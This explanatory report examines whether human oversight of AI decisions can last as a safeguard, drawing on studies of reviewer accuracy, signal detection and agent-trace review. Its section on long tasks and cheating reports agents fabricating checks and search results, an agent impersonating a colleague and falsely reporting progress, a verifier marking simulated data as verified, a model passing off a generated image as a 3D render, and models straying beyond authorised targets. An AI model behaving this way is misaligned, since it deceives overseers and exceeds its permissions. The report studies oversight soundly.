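# Whether human oversight of AI decisions can last as a safeguard, and the skills it requires

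## What it means for a person to oversee an AI decision

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system and step in when its output could do harm. Organisations rely on it because AI systems make mistakes, and because people tend to feel more comfortable with an automated decision about a loan, a job or a medical treatment when a human takes part in it. Banks that use machine learning to estimate the risk of default still treat the credit decision as a human judgment, according to Business Standard's *Time to train humans to keep AI in check*. The consumer goods company Unilever screens job applicants with AI but leaves the final choice to managers, and physicians at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, review the output of its AI diagnostic tools. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

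Human oversight of AI decisions has its roots in aviation, nuclear power and factory control. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an awkward arrangement in which a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the human operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. AI has made this checking harder, since the output is now often a long text or a computer program with no single right answer to compare it against. Lawmakers and companies still count on human checking as a safeguard, and whether it can remain one depends first on what the job consists of.

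### Oversight and mere presence

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a working definition of human oversight that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

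"Deliberate" in this definition means that someone has to assign the role, train the person who fills it and find it a place in the organisation, so a colleague who happens to notice a mistake is not overseeing the system. The definition also allows for several people who oversee the same system and see different aspects of its performance. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is overseeing the system, and so is an engineer who tracks its results over months to see whether accuracy is slipping. Both are overseers, but only the radiologist is a reviewer, a person who checks individual outputs.

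A person can be part of a decision process without overseeing it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe an employee who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without exercising judgment. This employee is not an overseer, because an overseer must be prepared and positioned to monitor consciously and to reduce risk substantially. Such empty oversight can also do harm. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes two hospitals that draw up treatment plans with the same AI tool, DocBot. One automates the plans fully, and the other has doctors review them. Patients may well trust the second hospital more even if its doctors never improve a plan, in which case the doctors' presence has raised trust without lowering risk.

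### Approving, watching and checking afterwards

In the strictest form of oversight, no AI decision takes effect until a person approves it. Many AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using tools such as a browser or a code editor) work this way. For example, an agent may propose deleting a file and wait for the user to click to approve. In a looser form, a person watches a running system, which continues unless someone stops it. A warehouse operator, for instance, follows the robots that fetch goods on a dashboard and halts any that is about to cause a problem. Baum and Laux call the approving person a gate and the watching person a switch.

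Checking a decision after it takes effect is too late to prevent an error in that decision. In the study behind *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read the logs of students' chats with an AI and gave feedback on its answers. Their corrections can improve what the AI tells later students, but they don't help students who already received bad answers. This arrangement differs from the others because the decision has already taken effect, not because more time has passed. An office that holds a week's decisions and inspects them before releasing any can still prevent every error in the batch.

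*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical weakness of each arrangement. Approving each case gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and under a heavy load reviewers start approving cases without properly checking them. Watching the system as it works keeps decisions fast but depends on vigilance, which declines over time. Reviewing overall results works at any volume but detects harm to individuals late. The usual advice is to combine these arrangements according to the stakes.

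Users also move from approving an AI agent's actions to watching them without anybody planning it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, studied people working with its coding agent, Claude Code. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without asking permission about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns against 5% for new users. This suggests that they were paying attention, though the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a less flattering way this shift can happen, called "approval fatigue", in which users who face one permission request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

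### Three aims, and three rates to measure them

Gaube and colleagues separate three aims of oversight, in rising order of difficulty. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. A driver does this when the car's lane-keeping switches off in heavy rain. Even handover requires the driver to know what is happening on the road at that moment. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. Systems also don't always signal that they have reached their limits. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the driver died.

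Error detection is harder because the system keeps running normally, so the person has to notice that an output is wrong. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI that transcribes and scores recorded job interviews. Poor audio garbles the transcript, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this lowers the score. A hiring manager who plays the recording, hears that the answer was good and sets the score aside has detected an error.

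The most demanding aim is synergy, also called complementarity, in which a person and an AI together decide better than either would alone. A driver achieves this when she follows a navigation app except where it sends her down a street she knows is closed for a market. She has to overrule the app when it is wrong but also, as is easy to forget, follow it when it is right.

Three rates determine whether a reviewer reduces errors. The error rate is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. The catch rate is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones. Suppose DocBot writes 1,000 treatment plans and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 10%. The reviewing doctor corrects 60 of the 100, a catch rate of 60%, but also spoils 45 of the 900 good plans, a false override rate of 5%. The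 hospital ends up with 40 missed errors and 45 new ones, a total of 85, compared with 100 without the doctor. If the doctor had spoiled 63 good plans (7%), the total would have been 103, more than without the review. The reviewer breaks even when the error rate times the catch rate equals the share of correct outputs times the false override rate.

Organisations seldom know how often their reviewers override an AI or what share of its errors they catch. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, suggests tracking both. Overrides are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret on its own, because a reviewer who changes almost nothing may have an excellent AI or may have stopped reading. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which outputs were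 wrong, so the checklist also recommends inserting deliberate anomalies, provided this harms nobody, and recording how operators respond.

### Four conditions, and a clerk who fails them

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked what must be true of the person. They arrived at four conditions, all of them matters of degree:

- **Causal power:** the person can actually change what the system does or what follows from it.
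- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through, which takes attention and a clear head.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected.

Suppose a clerk in a benefits office must approve 500 AI decisions a day and cannot see the case files. That volume is plausible. Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment* warns that a team used to reviewing 50 decisions a day may soon face 500. Working eight hours without a break, the clerk would have about 58 seconds for each decision.

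The reject button gives the clerk causal power only if rejections change what happens. If a supervisor routinely reverses them, the button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Poland's employment service came close to this with a profiling algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

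The clerk has no epistemic access at all. A refusal is wrong when it does not fit the claimant's circumstances, and those are recorded in a file the clerk does not have. The clerk might catch a missing name or an impossible date. Expertise or a lighter load would not help much, because even at 50 decisions a day, with almost ten minutes for each, the clerk would still not have the file.

The clerk's self-control is also doubtful. Sterz and colleagues note that a job can be so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, and that exhaustion also undermines self-control. As for intentions, the clerk may care about claimants and still work to the quota. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which produced welfare debt notices by comparing tax records with reported income, many employees passed notices on without proper review because management put volume ahead of accuracy.

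Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it. By that standard, the clerk is not to blame for the wrong refusals, despite approving every one.

A case at the US health insurer Cigna resembled the clerk's, though it involved no AI. Working from internal records, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged mismatches between a procedure and a diagnosis, and former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patient files. Cigna rejects this portrayal. It describes the process as simple code matching for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through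 this process. When one patient appealed against the denial of a $350 vitamin D test, a second Cigna doctor upheld it on the ground that the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent doctor then reviewed the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The two doctors drew opposite conclusions, so access to the record was not enough to settle the matter.

### The argument in five premises

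The case for relying on human oversight, now and in future, rests on five premises:

1. AI reasoning errs in ways that matter.
2. A person can find enough of the errors.
3. The person will act on the errors they find.
4. People with the necessary skills will be available.
5. All this stays true as AI improves.

All five are empirical, although "matter" and "enough" also carry a judgment about which harms are tolerable. No experiment can settle that part.

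Premise 1 would be false if audits showed that errors were so rare, or so easy to reverse, that checking for them wasn't worth the effort. An AI can also be too unreliable to be suitable for human oversight. The EDPS holds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be used until its developers have fixed it.

Evidence against premise 2 would show that competent reviewers catch few of an AI's errors even when they have time and the relevant facts. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this general kind, published in November 2026. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped to classify heart sounds, then cut its reliability in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% remarked unprompted that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked. The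 trial tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the researchers call their evidence initial.

Low accuracy alone does not show whether premise 2 or premise 3 failed. The DocBot doctor who corrected 60 wrong plans may have noticed 60 and fixed them all, or noticed 90 and let 30 go. To find out which, researchers have to ask reviewers what they believed and compare the answers with what they signed. If reviewers approved decisions they believed were wrong, that counts against premise 3. So does evidence that they put other goals first. The EDPS cites experiments on hiring and lending in which 1,400 professionals were no more inclined to follow an AI's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests above fairness.

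Premise 4 concerns training and the labour market, and employers can partly make it true by paying for training. Evidence that fewer people have done the work themselves, or that people who use AI every day are becoming less able to work without it, would count against the premise. Mitchell and colleagues expect this loss of ability, and argue that overseeing AI wears down the skills that oversight requires.

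Premise 5 is a forecast, so today's experiments bear on it only through trends. It would count against the premise if reviewers caught a smaller share of errors from one generation of models to the next, while the reviewers, their time and their materials stayed the same. A falling error rate would not refute it, since the same reviewer would have fewer errors to find, at least until errors became too rare to be worth searching for.

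## The argument from unreliable AI reasoning

The first of the five premises is that AI reasoning errs in ways that matter. People often go straight from there to the conclusion that a person must check what the AI decides. Written out, the inference runs like this:

1. The system sometimes reasons its way to a wrong decision.
2. Wrong decisions cause harm.
3. So something should check the decisions.
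4. So a person should check them.

Step 3 follows from the first two, provided the harm a check prevents outweighs the burden of checking. Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 alone. A supermarket needs to check inaccurate scales, but it uses a reference weight rather than a cashier's guess. Step 4 also requires the premise that people catch the system's errors, and do so better or more cheaply than other checks would. Evidence of AI's failures can't establish this premise, because it is a claim about people.

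### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many readers took as proof that AI doesn't really reason. The researchers tested large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate thoughts before they answer, on puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle (31 moves) almost every time. At around eight disks (255 moves) the models began to fail, and accuracy soon dropped to near zero. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help.

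In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that some of the failures were on a river-crossing puzzle that has no solution, because a boat for three can't get six or more pairs of passengers across. Lawsen also argued that models were cutting long answers short, and quoted one that said it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, models solved the 15-disk tower with high accuracy, though there were too few trials for firm statistics.

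Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found evidence for both sides. The model easily solved river crossings with 100 pairs once the researchers left out the impossible cases. But it still failed the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer could not fully explain the failure. Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the unsolvable crossings and the tallest towers but kept their main conclusion. They added that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before the models reached their output limit.

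The Apple team found the wrong moves with a program that simulates each puzzle and rejects illegal moves. So even if the models reasoned as badly as the paper claimed, no person had to check their moves. Later that year, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) described a method that also checks moves without people. It splits the task into single moves, has several AI calls vote on each one, and discards answers that show warning signs. The method solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million moves, without an error.

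A simple calculation shows why voting works. Suppose each call is right 99% of the time, the calls err independently, and all wrong calls pick the same wrong move. With one call per move, a million moves would contain about 10,000 errors. If the system instead keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead, the wrong answer wins with a probability of about (1/99)ᵏ. A lead of three leaves roughly one error in a million moves, and a lead of four roughly one in a hundred million. This depends on the calls erring independently. If every call misreads the same smudged date, voting will not correct the error.

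### What AI got right and wrong in late 2026

Recent results in mathematics weaken the claim that AI reasoning collapses on hard problems. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In 2026, AI systems disproved the unit distance conjecture and helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, both long-standing open questions.

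Results like these show what a system can do, but not how often it fails. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao in *FrontierMath Erdős*: "Successes are announced and failures are not." To measure a success rate, they gave five AIs the same 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the others solved none. Since human mathematicians hadn't solved these problems either, the low score is weak evidence about reliability in ordinary work.

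The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work by giving AI agents real freelance projects, such as 3D models, floor plans and data analysis. Human judges compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, did at least as well as the professional on 41.3% of projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. GPT-6 Astra did so on 20.8%, despite its near-perfect mathematics score. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index began, so progress has been fast, but the best model still fell short on more than half of the projects. Not every shortfall is a reasoning error, since a project can also fall short because, for example, its animation is ugly.

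How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to whether the agents will fail at it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compared earlier models' success rates with the time each project had taken a professional, and found no decline on the longer projects. A reviewer who focuses on cases that a person would find hard may therefore miss failures in easier ones.

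The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI that opened both pieces of work and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. The center calibrated this judge on four earlier models, where its overall acceptance rate matched the human judges' rate of about 3%. On two newer models, the AI judge accepted far too many projects. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when human judges had accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, when they had accepted 8.3%. This is some of the better evidence for step 4, although the study treated the human verdicts as correct, so it could not have detected the human judges' mistakes.

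AI also makes mistakes on questions that anyone could answer in a few minutes on an official website. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. When asked how to vote in one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot's on one in four and ChatGPT's on one in ten. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers reached Claude partly through its developer interface. However, the researchers said a comparison with the web version gave similar results.

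At an error rate of 13.9%, a reviewer who corrected half of the wrong answers would do more good than harm if they spoiled fewer than about 8% of the right ones, so a good reviewer has plenty to do. The first premise therefore holds, though in a narrower form than the Apple paper suggested. AI can reason through long and difficult problems, but it still gets ordinary things wrong often enough to matter, especially when the answer depends on something outside the text, such as an election calendar or a client's files.

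### One refusal, five kinds of error

Suppose a benefits office grants support to anyone who has been resident for two years or holds refugee status. In November 2026 its AI refuses a claimant and writes, "not resident for two years, therefore not eligible". This refusal could be wrong in at least five ways, depending on what else the model wrote and what the file contains.

| Kind of error | The model's reasoning | What reveals the error |
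|---|---|---|
| Invalid step | Support goes to two-year residents or refugees. She has lived here for 14 months. Therefore she is not eligible. | The reasoning itself, which never considers whether she is a refugee |
| False premise | Support goes to two-year residents or refugees. She arrived in March 2025 and is not a refugee. Therefore she is not eligible. | The file, which gives her arrival as March 2024 |
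| Omission | Support goes to two-year residents. She has lived here for 14 months. Therefore she is not eligible. | The rule, which also covers refugees like her |
| Invented source | Support goes to two-year residents or refugees. Under Circular 14, refugee status counts only after a year. She has lived here for 14 months and got her status in June. Therefore she is not eligible. | A search for Circular 14, which does not exist |
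| Wrong question | Support goes to two-year residents or refugees. She has lived here for 14 months and is not a refugee. Therefore she is not eligible. | Her letter, in which she applied for her brother, who is a refugee |

The invalid step is the only flaw a reviewer can find from the reasoning alone. Without knowing anything about the claimant, the reviewer can see that failing one of two alternative conditions doesn't settle her claim. But the reviewer learns only that the reasons don't support the refusal. If the file shows that she isn't a refugee, the refusal was still correct.

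In the other four cases the conclusion follows from the sentences before it, so careful reading alone doesn't reveal the error. Omissions are especially hard to catch because there is no false sentence to check. A reviewer would have to know the rule already to notice that half of it is missing. The clerk who approves 500 decisions a day without the case files might catch the invalid step and perhaps the missing half of the rule, but would never catch the misread date or the mix-up with the brother.

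Many invented sources have already got past expert readers. Bove (2026) reported in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found more than 4,000 references to works that don't exist. The share of papers containing at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Not all of these references came from AI, but Topaz thinks AI is very likely behind the increase. Publishers had not retracted 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit. Topaz himself had submitted a paper with a fabricated reference that an AI tool had inserted, and he found out only when the journal asked about it.

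### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A reviewer who reads a model's reasons may assume that those reasons produced the answer. In the dispute over the Apple puzzles, for example, Lawsen took a model's remark about not making the answer too long as the reason it stopped. But if the models had already made a wrong move by then, as the Apple team found in its own failed runs, the remark explains little about why the answer was wrong.

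More direct evidence comes from *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which examined what makes language models trust a source. Sources with bogus numbers influenced four models about as much as sources with plausible ones, while sources with a bogus method had almost no influence. The pattern was the same whether or not the models wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers conclude that the weakness is present before the written reasoning begins and that the reasoning does not correct it. If so, a model can write a careful paragraph about how far to trust a source even though something else has largely determined how far it does.

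Longer reasoning isn't necessarily better either. *HalluWorld* (2026) compared models with and without extended thinking. Extended thinking cut Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions it could answer by reading the given text carefully, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about what would happen next. The researchers suspect that extra reasoning gives a model more room to invent plausible intermediate steps, though they did not test this. A long, detailed explanation is therefore not a reason for a reviewer to check less.

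None of this shows that stated reasons are usually false. A reviewer who only wants to know whether one refusal is correct doesn't need to know how the model reached it. The reviewer can treat the stated reasons as an argument and check each premise against the file and the rule. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them, the refusal is correct.

The system's reasons are much less useful for predicting how it will treat the next claimant. Suppose the office's rule asks for "sufficient proof" of residence, and the model accepts a landlord's letter from some claimants but demands a signed lease from others. Each refusal comes with a reasonable explanation of why the evidence was weak. The inconsistency appears only when someone compares many decisions, which is a different task from reading the reasons for one.

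### Errors early in long tasks, and cheating

The model handles the support claim in three sentences, but AI agents may take hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. In one recorded run in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

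*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this run and identifies where 95 other failed runs by teams of AI agents went wrong. The median error occurred 18% of the way into the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was about two thirds of the run. In 42% of the runs, the agents had adequate information but made a wrong decision. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it had never performed, and in 11%, an agent misread or dropped something it had seen. Some agents answered the wrong question. In ten runs, the managing agent passed on a garbled or substituted task, so the agents doing the work never received the real one.

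In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. One agent assigned to verify results noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A reviewer might find the contradiction given the full record and time to read it, but not from the final answer alone.

Wang and colleagues also assessed which controls could have addressed each error. An independent judge reading the unused evidence could have done so in 74% of the runs and human review in 33%, and human review was never the most direct remedy. These findings are only weak evidence against the claim that a person must check unreliable AI reasoning. Claude, an AI, did all the labelling, no human checked a sample, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place to see whether they worked.

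The errors described so far have all been slips, but agents also cheat by delivering something that looks like the required work without having done it. In one Remote Labor Index project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture and delivered that as the render. Agents may also go beyond what a task permits. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would stray outside the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra never did, which suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour, at least where they test for it.

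Cheating is harder for a reviewer to catch than a mistake because the result may look better than honest work would have. A client who saw only the bathroom picture would have had no reason to complain. Someone had to open the 3D project and look at the geometry to discover the fake.

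## Whether reviewers can find errors in reasoning

The second premise is that a person can find enough of an AI's errors. Testing this requires measuring both the share of errors a reviewer catches and how often the reviewer objects to correct outputs, because a reviewer who objects to everything catches every error.

### Sensitivity and the willingness to object

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, explains how the two rates are related. Each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the levels overlap because some correct answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer objects when the suspicion passes a threshold.

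Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. It depends on knowledge, time and access to the facts. The threshold reflects only the reviewer's willingness to object. A manager who tells reviewers to be more critical lowers the threshold, so they catch more errors but also object to more correct outputs, without getting any better at telling the two apart.

If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, sensitivity is

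d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, F is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). A reviewer who flags wrong and correct outputs equally often has a d′ of 0 and might as well be guessing.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer flags 70% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. That makes 14 real errors and 49 false alarms, so only 14 of the 63 flags (22%) are real. The reviewer's d′ is about 2.2. With the same sensitivity but a different threshold, the results would look like this:

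| Willingness to object | Wrong outputs flagged (of 20) | Correct outputs flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Medium | 14 | 49 | 22% |
| High | 18 | 196 | 8% |

Which of these reviewers an organisation should prefer depends on how much worse a missed error is than a needless objection.

Whether review helps also depends on what happens to flagged outputs. If the outputs are yes-or-no decisions and the medium reviewer reverses every flagged one, the number of errors rises from 20 to 55, made up of six missed errors and 49 new ones. If each flagged case instead goes to someone who reads the file, that person reads 63 files rather than 1,000, and the review can do a lot of good.

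The same reviewer's flags also become less reliable when errors are rarer. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs had been wrong, the medium reviewer would have flagged 140 errors and 40 correct outputs, and 78% of the flags would have marked real errors.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who check AI outputs for unfairness as well as inaccuracy. The theory helps diagnose why a reviewer fails. The clerk who approves 500 decisions without seeing the files has a d′ close to zero for any error that only the file reveals. Urging the clerk to be more critical would lead to more objections without making them more accurate.

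### How many errors people find in human work

People also miss many errors when they check each other's work, so it would be unfair to judge people who check AI against a perfect inspector.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 peer reviewers at the BMJ, a medical journal, the same three papers. The researchers had planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each paper. On average, the reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Short training courses, either face to face or self-taught, made little difference.

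These figures may understate what the reviewers could see. One fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper, so a reviewer who finds one has little reason to keep looking. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from an earlier BMJ test of this kind recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted more. But this can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop and still found fewer errors than those who did. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted the most commonly found error, a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

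Spreadsheet inspectors do better. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and took steps to keep them from rushing. Working alone, they caught 63%. The average over eight laboratory experiments with 982 participants was also 63%. Panko also cites older experiments in which inspectors of computer programs caught about half of the errors.

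So a person who catches half of an AI's errors is doing about as well as people usually do when checking human work. The comparison is rough because none of these catch rates comes with a false alarm rate, and without one it's impossible to tell whether a reviewer is good at spotting errors or just flags a lot of work as wrong.

### Physicians and a failing AI

Most people who check AI see its answer as they work and don't know whether it contains an error. The heart-sound trial mentioned earlier reproduced both conditions. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, call their 48 participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 experienced doctors.

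Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. Half of each block was abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they scripted its recommendations to be right on 90% of the sounds in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

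Participants scored 81% in the first block, less than the AI alone would have scored. From the second block on they did better than the AI, so they must have overruled some of its errors, but they did worse than physicians working without it. In the last block they scored 58%, not far above the 50% that tossing a coin would have given. Their oversight therefore limited the damage from a broken AI, but patients would have been better off if the hospital had switched the AI off.

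The unaided figure comes from the 24 participants assigned to judge first, who recorded their own answer, then saw the recommendation and could revise. The other 24 saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The researchers expected judging first to help, because people who have already formed a view should be harder to sway. Over the whole experiment it made no difference, and in the last block the group that judged first scored lower, 52% against 65%.

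In the last block, every AI recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants who first disagreed with the AI were right, and those who then switched to its answer gave up a correct one. The group's final answers were worse than its first answers, so at least some participants had heard the sound correctly and deferred anyway. This counts more against the third premise, that people act on the errors they find, than against the second.

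Judging first did not help participants notice the AI's decline either, since only three people in each group mentioned it unprompted. Instead, participants seem to have started doubting themselves. Those who judged first became less confident in their unaided answers over the experiment, although those answers did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led physicians to question their own judgment rather than the AI's.

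A moderate decline in an AI's accuracy is hard to notice. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, makes errors independently of the AI, and never learns the true diagnosis. The physician can then detect a decline only from how often the two disagree. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they will disagree on about 2.6 of every ten sounds. If its accuracy falls to 60%, they will disagree on 4.4, and at 50%, on five. Over ten cases, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. But if the AI is always wrong, they will disagree on eight of ten, which ought to be hard to miss.

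In the experiment, reliability always fell in the same order, so the researchers can't rule out that the order affected the results. It also fell far faster than it probably would in a clinic. The researchers can't tell whether the last block was so bad because of the wrong recommendations or the mismatched pictures. Participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information, but their task was easier than a real one in that they had no competing work and could replay each sound as often as they liked. The results held when the researchers took experience and self-rated skill into account, though with only 11 experienced doctors the trial provides little evidence about specialists.

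### Checking the work of an AI agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the record of an AI agent's work, which can run to dozens of screenshots. Their agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser on a person's behalf and lists its steps with text and screenshots. In each of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company who had some familiarity with agents looked for its mistakes.

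In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. In another task, the agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in a pizza order. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart held only two.

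Many participants complained that the records were long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays on finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Each display came with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. Participants' explanations for accepting wrong answers are more informative. They often wrote that the agent had gone about the task sensibly, and one explained that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But a sensible plan doesn't show that the agent carried out each step correctly.

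For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record and linked each item to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants used both the old and the new display, on different tasks, and half of the answers they judged were wrong. They took 230 seconds on average to recognise a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the old, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

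Accuracy rose from 73% with the old display to 77% with the new one, or from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The improvement came entirely from false alarms, which fell from two to none.

The new display did change how confident participants felt. Those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 7 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one. Those who correctly rejected a wrong answer with the new display averaged 4.2, so participants who missed an error were, on average, more confident than those who caught one.

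The way the checklist worked may explain this. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick that looked like the result of a check. Participants could have discovered the error by opening the website, as some did, but several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

### Finding the faulty step

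Experiments on written reasoning usually make the reviewer's task easier, because everything needed to find the error is on the page. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 university students checked solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions of four to seven steps, nine of which contained a planted error.

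University students who read the solutions as plain text, with no time limit, judged 73.5% of them correctly. A student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%, so a better measure is how often students named the exact faulty step. They did so 66% of the time, even though the arithmetic was meant for schoolchildren.

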